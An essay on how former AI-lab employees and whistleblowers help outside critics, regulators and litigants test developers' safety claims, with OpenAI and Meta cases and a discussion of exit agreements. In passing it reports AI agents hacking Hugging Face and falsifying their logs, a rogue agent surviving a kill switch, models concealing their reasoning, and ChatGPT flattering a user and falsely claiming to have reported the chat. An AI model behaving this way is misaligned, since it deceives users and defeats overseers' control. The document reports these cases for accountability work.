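# Former Employees and Whistleblowers as Technical Resources for Outside Challengers of AI Developers

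## Why outsiders depend on people who have worked inside

Companies that train the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, regularly make public claims about how safe those models are. A safety claim is a developer's statement about how safe a system is, how the company tested it, or which safeguards and procedures its staff followed. An outside challenger is anyone outside the company who contests such a claim, whether a critic, journalist, advocacy group, evaluator, regulator, legislator or litigant. Challengers rarely make much progress using public evidence alone, because most of the records that would settle the dispute are on the developer's servers.

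A former insider is someone who worked at an AI developer and left voluntarily or was dismissed. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger, though statutes define the term more narrowly and in different ways. Many former insiders never become whistleblowers. For example, someone who helps a reporter interpret a published test result discloses nothing secret but may save the reporter from a serious mistake.

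In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI stated in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study risks from AI, had just spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the same events. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their remit. The guardrail claim may well be right, but readers of the two reports, which came out on the same day, have only OpenAI's word for it.

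### What developers publish and what they keep

Developers publish three main kinds of safety document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which risks the developer measures and what it will do at given levels of danger. An incident report, like OpenAI's, gives the company's account of something that went wrong.

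These documents vary widely in how much they reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that system cards often omit details of method, and that some mention outside evaluators only in general terms or without naming them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 developers in 2024 on how much they disclosed. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for the measures taken against them. Those scores predate California's SB 53, which requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. However, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the statute does not specify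 what information about those models a developer must disclose or make public.

The material that stays inside the company includes training records (which data, which runs, which behaviour the company rewarded), unreleased models, full results of internal tests, logs of what models did, and the discussions in which staff weighed a risk and decided to go ahead. Charnock and colleagues list questions they think developers should answer about internal models, such as how long the models run without a human steering them and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. An employee on the right team could probably answer either question from memory.

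Some of this secrecy is justified. Details of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon should not be in a system card, and a developer's training methods are often trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that the law protects from unauthorised disclosure. The same protection covers material that would embarrass the company. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats intellectual property as the most important barrier to whistleblowing about AI because it so often hides the crucial information. Bommasani and colleagues offer a precedent from the energy industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company told the public that the projections were speculative. The case shows how much a company's public statements can differ from its internal findings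 when outsiders see only the statements, though it is not evidence about any AI developer.

### Levels of outside access

Specialists classify access by how much of the system the outsider can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access also lets the outsider retrain the model and see its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as source code, documentation and the findings of internal tests. In practice, an outsider's access tends to deepen in four steps.

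Anyone can use a company's public chatbot to test the claim that it refuses some kind of dangerous request, since a single clear counterexample refutes the claim. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled testing. But using the chatbot cannot show whether the company finished the tests its safety framework required before release. Many developers' terms of service also prohibit safety research. Bommasani and colleagues report that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour from such terms.

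Evaluators need the developer's cooperation to query a model with its safeguards removed. That version does not refuse requests and lacks the filters that normally block certain inputs and outputs, so evaluators can test a claim about capability, such as that the model cannot produce a working cyberattack, without refusals hiding what it can do. Testing whether the released product's safeguards hold requires the released version, which even evaluators who are given the safeguards to test may not get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but the institute was unable to verify the final configuration before the model went on sale.

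An outsider who can inspect a model's weights and logs can check an account of what the model did. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, from which they worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The logs were imperfect evidence, since agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. Outsiders usually still cannot check a claim about what went into training, such as a developer's claim that it kept a benchmark's answers out of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically does not include the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR asked for access to training data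 after the Hugging Face attack, because finding the cause of such behaviour means tracing it back through training.

Interviewing staff is the deepest of the four, and the only one that examines what a company does in practice rather than the artefacts it produces. Auditors can use it to test the claim that a company followed its own release procedure. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors cannot judge how far to trust a document without knowing who is responsible for what, how the document was produced and what incentives its writers faced. They propose interviewing people in safety, security, policy and product teams, as part of an audit that would last months and cost perhaps $1 million or more. They say that even this audit could not establish that the company has no undisclosed training runs, because it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Interviewees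 may also not know the answer, and they are talking about an employer who can fire them.

### What a former insider can supply

Former insiders offer a partial substitute for the deeper kinds of access, and they do so in four ways.

People who have worked inside an AI developer know facts about its practices that outsiders may not. In 2024 the firm Gladstone AI wrote a report for the US State Department after speaking with more than 200 experts, including employees of leading developers. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes one of the report's sources, a person with "direct knowledge" of a developer's practices, who judged that the company was gaming its evaluations by tuning models to pass questions known in advance. An outside tester would struggle to discover this, because a model tuned in this way looks safe. But this is one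 unnamed person's judgment about one unnamed company, so a challenger who wanted to rely on it would need supporting evidence that does not depend on that person.

Former employees know which records exist, so they can help outsiders make specific requests. A developer can easily answer a request for "all safety documents" with very little, but it is much harder to deflect a request for the minutes of a particular review meeting or a particular monitoring tool's log. This knowledge matters most for systems that never reach the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently determine what internal systems a developer has, what those systems can do or how staff use them.

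People who have worked inside AI developers can interpret technical documents. A benchmark score in a system card means little until the reader knows whether the model had tools, how many attempts it got and which version was tested. Bullock and Arnold (2025) suggest in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with both the information and the expertise to identify its risks. Developers also keep hiring independent experts. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists economists and philosophers who left universities for AI companies in 2026, and puts the pay of an entry-level research economist at Anthropic at nearly three times that of a typical American professor in the relevant fields.

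People who have worked inside a company can also judge whether a practice it describes is plausible. If the company says that an expert reviews every change to its training code, someone who has worked on that code knows roughly how many changes arrive in a day and how many reviewers there are. Their judgment is still an opinion, and it dates quickly because working methods change within months, so it is more useful for deciding where to look than for proving anything.

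A former member of a monitoring team could help outsiders check OpenAI's guardrail claim. They might know whether anyone had run the agents' transcripts through the production system, and where the results would be. They could also explain what score counts as "detected", and say whether an alert at that level would normally reach a human in time to stop an attack.

### Former employees, current employees and contractors

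Former employees can no longer lose their jobs at the company, but they are often still bound by contracts with it. A nondisclosure agreement forbids passing on a company's confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with public information. Former employees' inside knowledge also extends only to the day they leave, and they do not always choose that day. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

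Current employees who report know what is happening now and can still look things up, but they have more to lose than former employees. Perrigo writes that many of those who confided in Gladstone expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. In 2024 a group of current and former employees signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Some speak anonymously instead. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers. The number of sources is impressive, but readers cannot tell which of them saw the tests and which heard about them from colleagues. The law forbids retaliation for some reports, known as protected disclosures, if they concern a matter it covers and go to a recipient it recognizes.

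Contractors, such as testers and people who prepare training data, work for a developer without being its employees. They may know one task in great detail but nothing about the decisions around it. Their legal position is also less certain than that of employees. Bommasani and colleagues say a central question is whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors, and note that covering them might require developers to set up additional reporting channels.

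### What each challenger can compel

An insider's knowledge is more useful to some challengers than to others, because challengers differ greatly in what they can force a developer to hand over.

| Challenger | Can compel | Can only request |
|---|---|---|
| Critics, journalists, advocacy groups | Nothing from the developer | Comment, documents, interviews |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever their agreement with the developer grants | Wider access, more time, fewer redactions |
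| Regulators | Reports and records that a statute entitles them to | Anything beyond the statute |
| Legislators | Testimony and documents, if a committee issues a subpoena | Briefings and answers to letters from individual members |
| Litigants | Relevant documents and sworn testimony, once a court allows discovery | Nearly everything before that stage |

An independent evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. In an embedded evaluation, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In both cases, the developer sets most of the terms. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the full episode ran for about two months. Earlier that year, Anthropic,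 Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

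Regulators have firmer powers on paper, though in mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold still described the US government's authority to gather information about AI risks as "almost nonexistent". States have since added some authority. New York, for example, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model there. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies a circular problem in such laws. A regulator cannot demand facts about a model's computing power, capabilities or uses until it has shown that the law applies, and it needs those facts to show this. A former insider can solve this problem by telling the regulator that the model exists.

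Legislators face a similar problem earlier, when they decide whether to act. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam says he believes the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but cannot know for sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Litigants can eventually demand more than almost anyone else, including internal messages and testimony under oath. But they must first plead a case that survives a motion to dismiss, using what they knew before the developer turned over its files.

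## Choosing a safety claim that inside knowledge can test

Challengers who can't force a developer to disclose much need to pick a claim that a former insider could show to be false. Many public statements about safety are too vague for that. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems". No former employee could disprove this, because it doesn't specify how the company measures safety or which other systems it is comparing its own with.

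A testable statement names a system or a team, an event or a quantity, and a date. "We test our models thoroughly" might become "staff completed every test that our safety framework requires before we released this model". The second version still favours the company and may well be true, but one required test completed after the release would refute it. Both sides can agree on that before anyone looks at the records.

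Accusations need the same treatment. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work. These general statements gave outsiders little to check. But Leike had also written that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" (the processing power needed to train and run models), which a reporter could test by asking other people who knew the team how much it had received.

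### Five kinds of safety claim

Most safety claims are about resources committed, procedures followed, test results, safeguards in operation, or predictions.

| Kind of claim | What a former insider could know at first hand | Record that would settle it | How soon the knowledge goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources committed | What their team asked for and what it got | Budgets, allocation logs, staff lists | About a quarter, or at the next reorganisation |
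| Procedures followed | Whether a review took place before launch, and how long testing lasted | Dated approvals, minutes, test schedules | At the next release or revision of the framework |
| Test results | Which version of the model staff tested, with what settings, and which results they left out | Evaluation logs tied to a model version | When the company replaces the model |
| Safeguards in operation | Whether a monitor was on, what it covered and who read its alerts | Configuration history, alert logs | Within weeks, sometimes days |
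| Predictions | What colleagues and managers expected, and why | Internal forecasts and messages, and eventually the event itself | With each new generation of models |

The estimates in the last column are rough and apply only to claims about the present. What an employee saw at a review meeting in March 2024 remains true of that meeting, although memories fade and companies delete logs. So it usually helps to make the claim about a period when the insider worked there. Someone who left OpenAI in May 2024 can still say whether the company turned down its safety researchers' requests for chips that spring, but could not say by that autumn whether it was still doing so. The practice also has to be judged by the standard in force at the time, since developers revise their safety frameworks and a practice that breaks the current version may have complied with an older one.

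Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, made a claim about staffing that has held up fairly well. In August 2024, he told Goldman that only about 16 people remained of the about 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work). Kokotajlo had been gone for four months and must have learned of some departures from others. But outsiders can easily confirm resignations, and Goldman's article names ten people who had left. The definition of the group is weaker. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, so OpenAI could reach a different total by counting differently.

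### Resources: OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than humans. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ten months later both of the team's leaders, Leike and OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it had never received anything close to 20%.

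The sources described how the shortage came about. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular share was far below the pledge. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but the sources said that leadership routinely rejected the team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, a vice president, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but an outsider now knew which records to ask for and who had taken part in the decisions.

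The six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, so readers cannot judge how close each of them was to the budget. Five said access to compute had worsened after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then reinstated him, while the sixth said the problem had existed from the start. This disagreement slightly strengthens the account, since people repeating an agreed story would probably have given the same timing.

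It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its pledge than whether the team was short of compute. One source told Kahn that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. If OpenAI had spread 20% of its July 2023 compute evenly over 48 months, the team would have been due only about 4% of that compute by May 2024, so it could have received "nothing close to 20%" without OpenAI falling behind that schedule. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide it.

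There is also a dispute about who was supposed to get the compute. In its announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, described the new team as its main research bet on that problem, and said that many other teams would contribute. In a letter to US senators later in 2024, OpenAI said that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding that commitment. This reading is broader than the announcement because ordinary product safety work could count towards the total. Someone from the Superalignment team, who saw only that team's budget, therefore could not refute OpenAI's version alone.

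The sources therefore provide strong evidence that OpenAI repeatedly refused compute to the team it had presented as central to the pledge. Their evidence is weaker for the claim in Kahn's headline that OpenAI "never delivered", at least if that refers to the literal promise. To determine whether OpenAI kept that promise, a challenger would need to know how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it allocated to each team whose work it counts as safety. A former employee in finance or infrastructure might know more about both than a safety researcher.

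### Procedures: days, dates and approvals

Claims about procedure are often the easiest to phrase well because companies record when things happen. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that, according to people familiar with the situation, OpenAI gave staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. Test logs and the launch date would confirm or refute that number. Nine days of testing would show that OpenAI broke a rule only if the company had promised a longer period or staff had to drop a required test to meet the deadline. Someone who ran the tests could say whether staff dropped a required one.

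The order of events can matter more than the length of testing. Kokotajlo's account of an early test of GPT-4 in India depended on whether the test began before it had the required approval, which someone could check with two dated documents.

### Test results: Meta's Llama 4 benchmarks

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with benchmark scores that outsiders soon questioned. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* reports that many independent testers got results that did not match Meta's. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the gaps to differences between the cloud services running the models.

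Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a startup, contradicted that explanation in a January 2026 interview with Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times, which Ars Technica republished (Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*). Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models for ...". A reader of Meta's table might have thought that one model had earned all the scores in a row, when several variants had each contributed its best scores.

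LeCun's remarks gave outsiders a senior insider's account of why the scores differed, but added little to what they knew about the scores. As The Decoder points out, the use of different models had come to light almost immediately after the release. A tester who gets a lower score than the developer cannot easily tell whether the developer cheated, the tester set the model up badly, or the two ran different versions. LeCun said which of these explanations applied, and also spoke of a motive.

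LeCun's statement is limited evidence. In the quoted remarks, he does not identify the benchmarks or say how large the effect was, nor does he say whether he saw the evaluations himself or heard about them from colleagues. He was also leaving a company whose AI strategy he disagreed with. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", which would fit serious misconduct, but this is also LeCun's account. Meta's evaluation logs would settle the question if they record which version of the model produced each published score.

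The disputed scores measured ability rather than safety. A developer could mislead in the same way about safety by testing a cautious version of a model for refusals and a more compliant version for helpfulness, then publishing both scores under one name. A challenger who suspects this should ask a former member of the evaluation team whether every number in the table came from the version that customers received.

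### Safeguards: what OpenAI had switched on

OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 set off a dispute about safeguards that inside knowledge could only partly resolve. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it activated the associated safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that the release still violated California's SB 53, and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance". The group's objection was about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides what it can do.

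OpenAI said at the time that its framework did not require those safeguards in this case. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after the Hugging Face attack, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented them for large-scale use of models by its own staff. A former employee could say from experience whether a particular monitor was running on internal agents in February. They could not settle what the framework required, because that depends on its wording, though someone who had helped write it could explain what the drafters intended. A challenger should keep the two questions separate, or the company can answer the one about wording without answering the one about the monitor.

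Steven Adler has taken a different approach, relying more on expertise than on secrets. He led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, left in late 2024, and has since published analyses of the company's products. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he examined an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of the facts. He wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests, so it did not know the model was behaving contrary to the company's own goals.

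Adler had left months before the update, so he could not have seen this for himself, but he could rely on OpenAI's published account of the failure. OpenAI explained that it tests promising updates on a small number of users, comparing measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and that several changes which had each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's offline evaluations missed the problem and that its testers had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy. Some testers noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users had rated it well. Adler's account of the missing tests agrees with the company's. His experience was more useful when he went on to ask what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

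In October 2025 Adler published a more detailed study of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) describes a 21-day decline in May and notes that Brooks had no history of mental illness. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler set out to study the whole chat log of about a million words. He found that ChatGPT had told Brooks several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, which Nolan reports was false.

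Adler also measured the flattery by running the transcript through open-source classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had developed to label chatbot messages for sycophancy and related behaviour. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler argued that OpenAI already had a tool that could have raised an alarm.

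This is strong evidence about the conversation. Anyone with the transcript could run the same classifiers and get much the same numbers, and OpenAI would find it awkward to dismiss a tool it had helped to build. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT in general. Adler studied one conversation, which attracted attention because it went badly, and the percentages mean less without the classifiers' scores for ordinary chats. The study also could not show what OpenAI was running internally, which an employee on the monitoring team in May 2025 would know. Futurism wrote that the company seemingly was not using the classifiers, or had not said so if it was.

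OpenAI published broader numbers later that month. Santa Clara University quotes OpenAI's estimate that around 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI had recently reported 800 million weekly users, so this comes to about 560,000 people a week. The next day in the New York Times, Adler questioned the company's transparency. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates, and that it warned that future measurements might not be comparable with these. A challenger therefore could not use the figures to check whether the problem was shrinking. A former insider who had worked on the estimate could explain what counted as a "possible sign" and say whether OpenAI had earlier figures it could have published with these.

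### Predictions: what the company expects

Predictions are the hardest safety claims to test with inside knowledge, because former employees cannot observe the future any better than other experts can. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A forecast with a date will eventually prove right or wrong, but nobody can use it to hold a company to account before then. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* reports critics' objection that such warnings are unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them, which is a little too strong for forecasts with dates.

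But a former insider can report what people at the company expected. Miles Brundage, who had led a team at OpenAI on readiness for artificial general intelligence, wrote when he left in October 2024 that no frontier lab was ready for it, and neither was the world. He added, in a remark Meyer quotes, that he did not think this was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". The leaders' messages and planning documents from 2024 would be evidence of whether they privately agreed, which is a question of fact even though readiness itself is a matter of judgment. If a developer's public forecasts are much more reassuring than its internal ones, a challenger can show the difference without proving which forecast is right.

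### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic, in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". His work had put him in a good position to know about the company's safety claims. According to The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches.

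News reports quoted mostly judgments from the essay. Mint cites Robinson's view that the future depends on "wisdom that Silicon Valley lacks" and that OpenAI's safety approach begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He also wrote that the company was falling short of the level of care he believed was needed. Robinson's experience is a good reason to take these views seriously, but no document could prove them, and a colleague who had worked on the same 12 launches could disagree in good faith.

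A few of Robinson's points can be checked. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Logs would show when someone used the switch and what the agent did afterwards. Robinson also wrote that OpenAI and other labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear plants or airports. A challenger could test part of that claim by asking how many independent safeguards would have to fail before an agent could reach outside systems. Robinson may know the answer for OpenAI, but he would know much less about its competitors, so checking his description of the Hugging Face attack as "typical of the industry" would require incident records from several companies.

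OpenAI did not dispute any of these points in the statements the press carried. Mint reports that the company said it was working more with external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. A spokesperson added that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. This last claim had some public support, since OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model that week after researchers raised concerns in internal testing, and had paused training of its most advanced models. But the company decides when it "needs" to slow down, so the general assurance is about as hard to test as Robinson's criticism.

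Robinson seems to have chosen his subject deliberately. He wrote that people should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, and he may also have wanted to avoid confidential details. But an outside challenger could learn more by questioning him than by reading his essay. A person who led 12 safety reports would probably remember whether a draft contained a result that the published version left out, how late the test results arrived, and who could delay a launch.

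### Rewriting a broad accusation

Robinson's complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care shows how to turn a broad accusation into a checkable claim.

1. Find the words that describe something the company did. "Enough care" is an opinion, but "sprints" is about time, and time can be counted.
2. Add a system, a quantity and a period. The claim might become: "For at least one frontier model released in 2026, OpenAI gave its staff fewer than ten days to run the required safety tests on the final version." Robinson has not alleged this. The threshold comes from the nine days that Meyer's sources reported for GPT-4o.
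3. Decide what would refute the claim, and write down the company's best reply. Ten days or more for every such model would refute it. If the claim held up, OpenAI might still answer that staff had spent weeks on a nearly identical earlier version, or that automated tests now run faster. So the challenger should also ask which tests staff repeated on the final version and which they skipped.
4. Ask how the former insider knows, and when they last knew. Someone who compiled the safety reports would have seen test results come in and could date them for launches before October 2026. They might have only a colleague's word for the day on which the final version was ready.
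5. Name the record that would settle the matter and the people who hold it. Here it would be the timestamps on the final model version and on each test run, together with the release approval. A journalist, who cannot compel the developer to produce them, would need a second former employee who had worked on the same launch.

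## What contracts and trade secret law let a former employee say

AI developers generally make new staff sign confidentiality agreements, so a former employee who remembers exactly when a safety test ran may still be unable to tell a journalist. Some people sign further promises when they leave. Anyone who wants their help should first find out what they signed. Someone who signed only a confidentiality agreement can still criticise the company, but a non-disparagement clause may prevent that too.

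### What each restraint forbids

Nondisclosure agreements usually cover far more than technical secrets. William Saunders, who left OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that a company can define confidential information as everything about it that isn't public. His example is a company whose staff openly say they don't care whether its systems make fair decisions. An employee couldn't repeat this outside the company, although it reveals nothing about how the technology works. These agreements typically continue after the job ends, often for as long as the information stays secret. The company enforces them by suing for damages or asking a court to order the person to stop. Few people in the technology industry have publicly taken that risk. One example in *Private Accountability in the Age of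 Artificial Intelligence* is Christopher Wylie, who revealed in 2018 how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles.

A non-disparagement clause applies even to true statements, and it lasts as long as the contract specifies, which at OpenAI was for life. In California, an employer can't use a separation agreement to stop someone from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. But releasing a model after hasty testing may not be unlawful, so this rule may not protect a former employee who talks about it.

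Companies may also threaten to cancel shares a former employee has already earned ("vested" equity), or refuse to let the person sell them. Neither step requires a lawsuit, so the former employee has to go to court to get the money back. The threat lasts until the person has sold the shares.

Trade secret claims don't depend on a contract. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over a trade secret that it took reasonable steps to protect. The court can order the defendant to stop, award damages, and double them if the disclosure was wilful and malicious. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, and stealing a trade secret can also be a crime.

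Compulsory arbitration sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and it usually still applies after the job ends. It doesn't forbid speech, but outside challengers lose the public filings and hearings that a lawsuit would have produced. Developers generally don't publish their employment contracts, so outsiders can rarely tell which developers require arbitration. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes a law that would void arbitration and nondisclosure terms where they prohibit the disclosure of protected information.

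Non-compete terms stop people from joining a rival for a fixed period, but they don't prevent criticism. California refuses to enforce nearly all of them, while Britain allows reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year. A long notice period does more to keep people quiet, because someone serving it is still an employee and owes the company loyalty. By the time it ends, much of what they know about the company's safeguards will be out of date.

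### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release that waived legal claims against the company and contained nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the first report on these terms, by Kelsey Piper of Vox. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

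Employees who signed got to keep equity they had already earned. Piper later published a termination letter that gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases she reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. An OpenAI representative refused one employee's request for another week. A representative warned the second employee that not signing "could impact your equity". California requires employers to allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement. A seven-day deadline would normally meet that rule, but it leaves little time to find a lawyer who understands private-company equity.

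One former employee turned down the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that if he didn't sign, he would be ineligible for future tender offers, which are occasional chances for people to sell their shares. A private company's shares have no open market, so someone excluded from these sales might hold shares worth millions of dollars and be unable to sell them, even though OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing back.

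### How the terms became public

The agreement's secrecy clause bound only people who signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, reconstructs the events. On May 11 he confirmed on the online forum LessWrong that he had declined to sign and had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

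Piper published her first story on May 17 and later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On May 18, chief executive Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then obtained incorporation documents, dated April 2023 and signed by Altman, for the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. They gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

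Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read the clause. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the accusation under his own name in a court declaration.

On May 23 OpenAI reversed its policy. In a memo reported by CNBC and carried by NBC Los Angeles, it promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms (the latter forbid recruiting former colleagues). OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

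The release excluded agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, not all of them. Senior people probably negotiated mutual terms more often, so some of those who knew most may still be unable to criticise OpenAI. According to AIWI, five people have publicly confirmed their release, while one outside estimate is that more than 500 may have signed non-disparagement agreements. A challenger should therefore ask anyone who left before May 2024 whether they have the release in writing.

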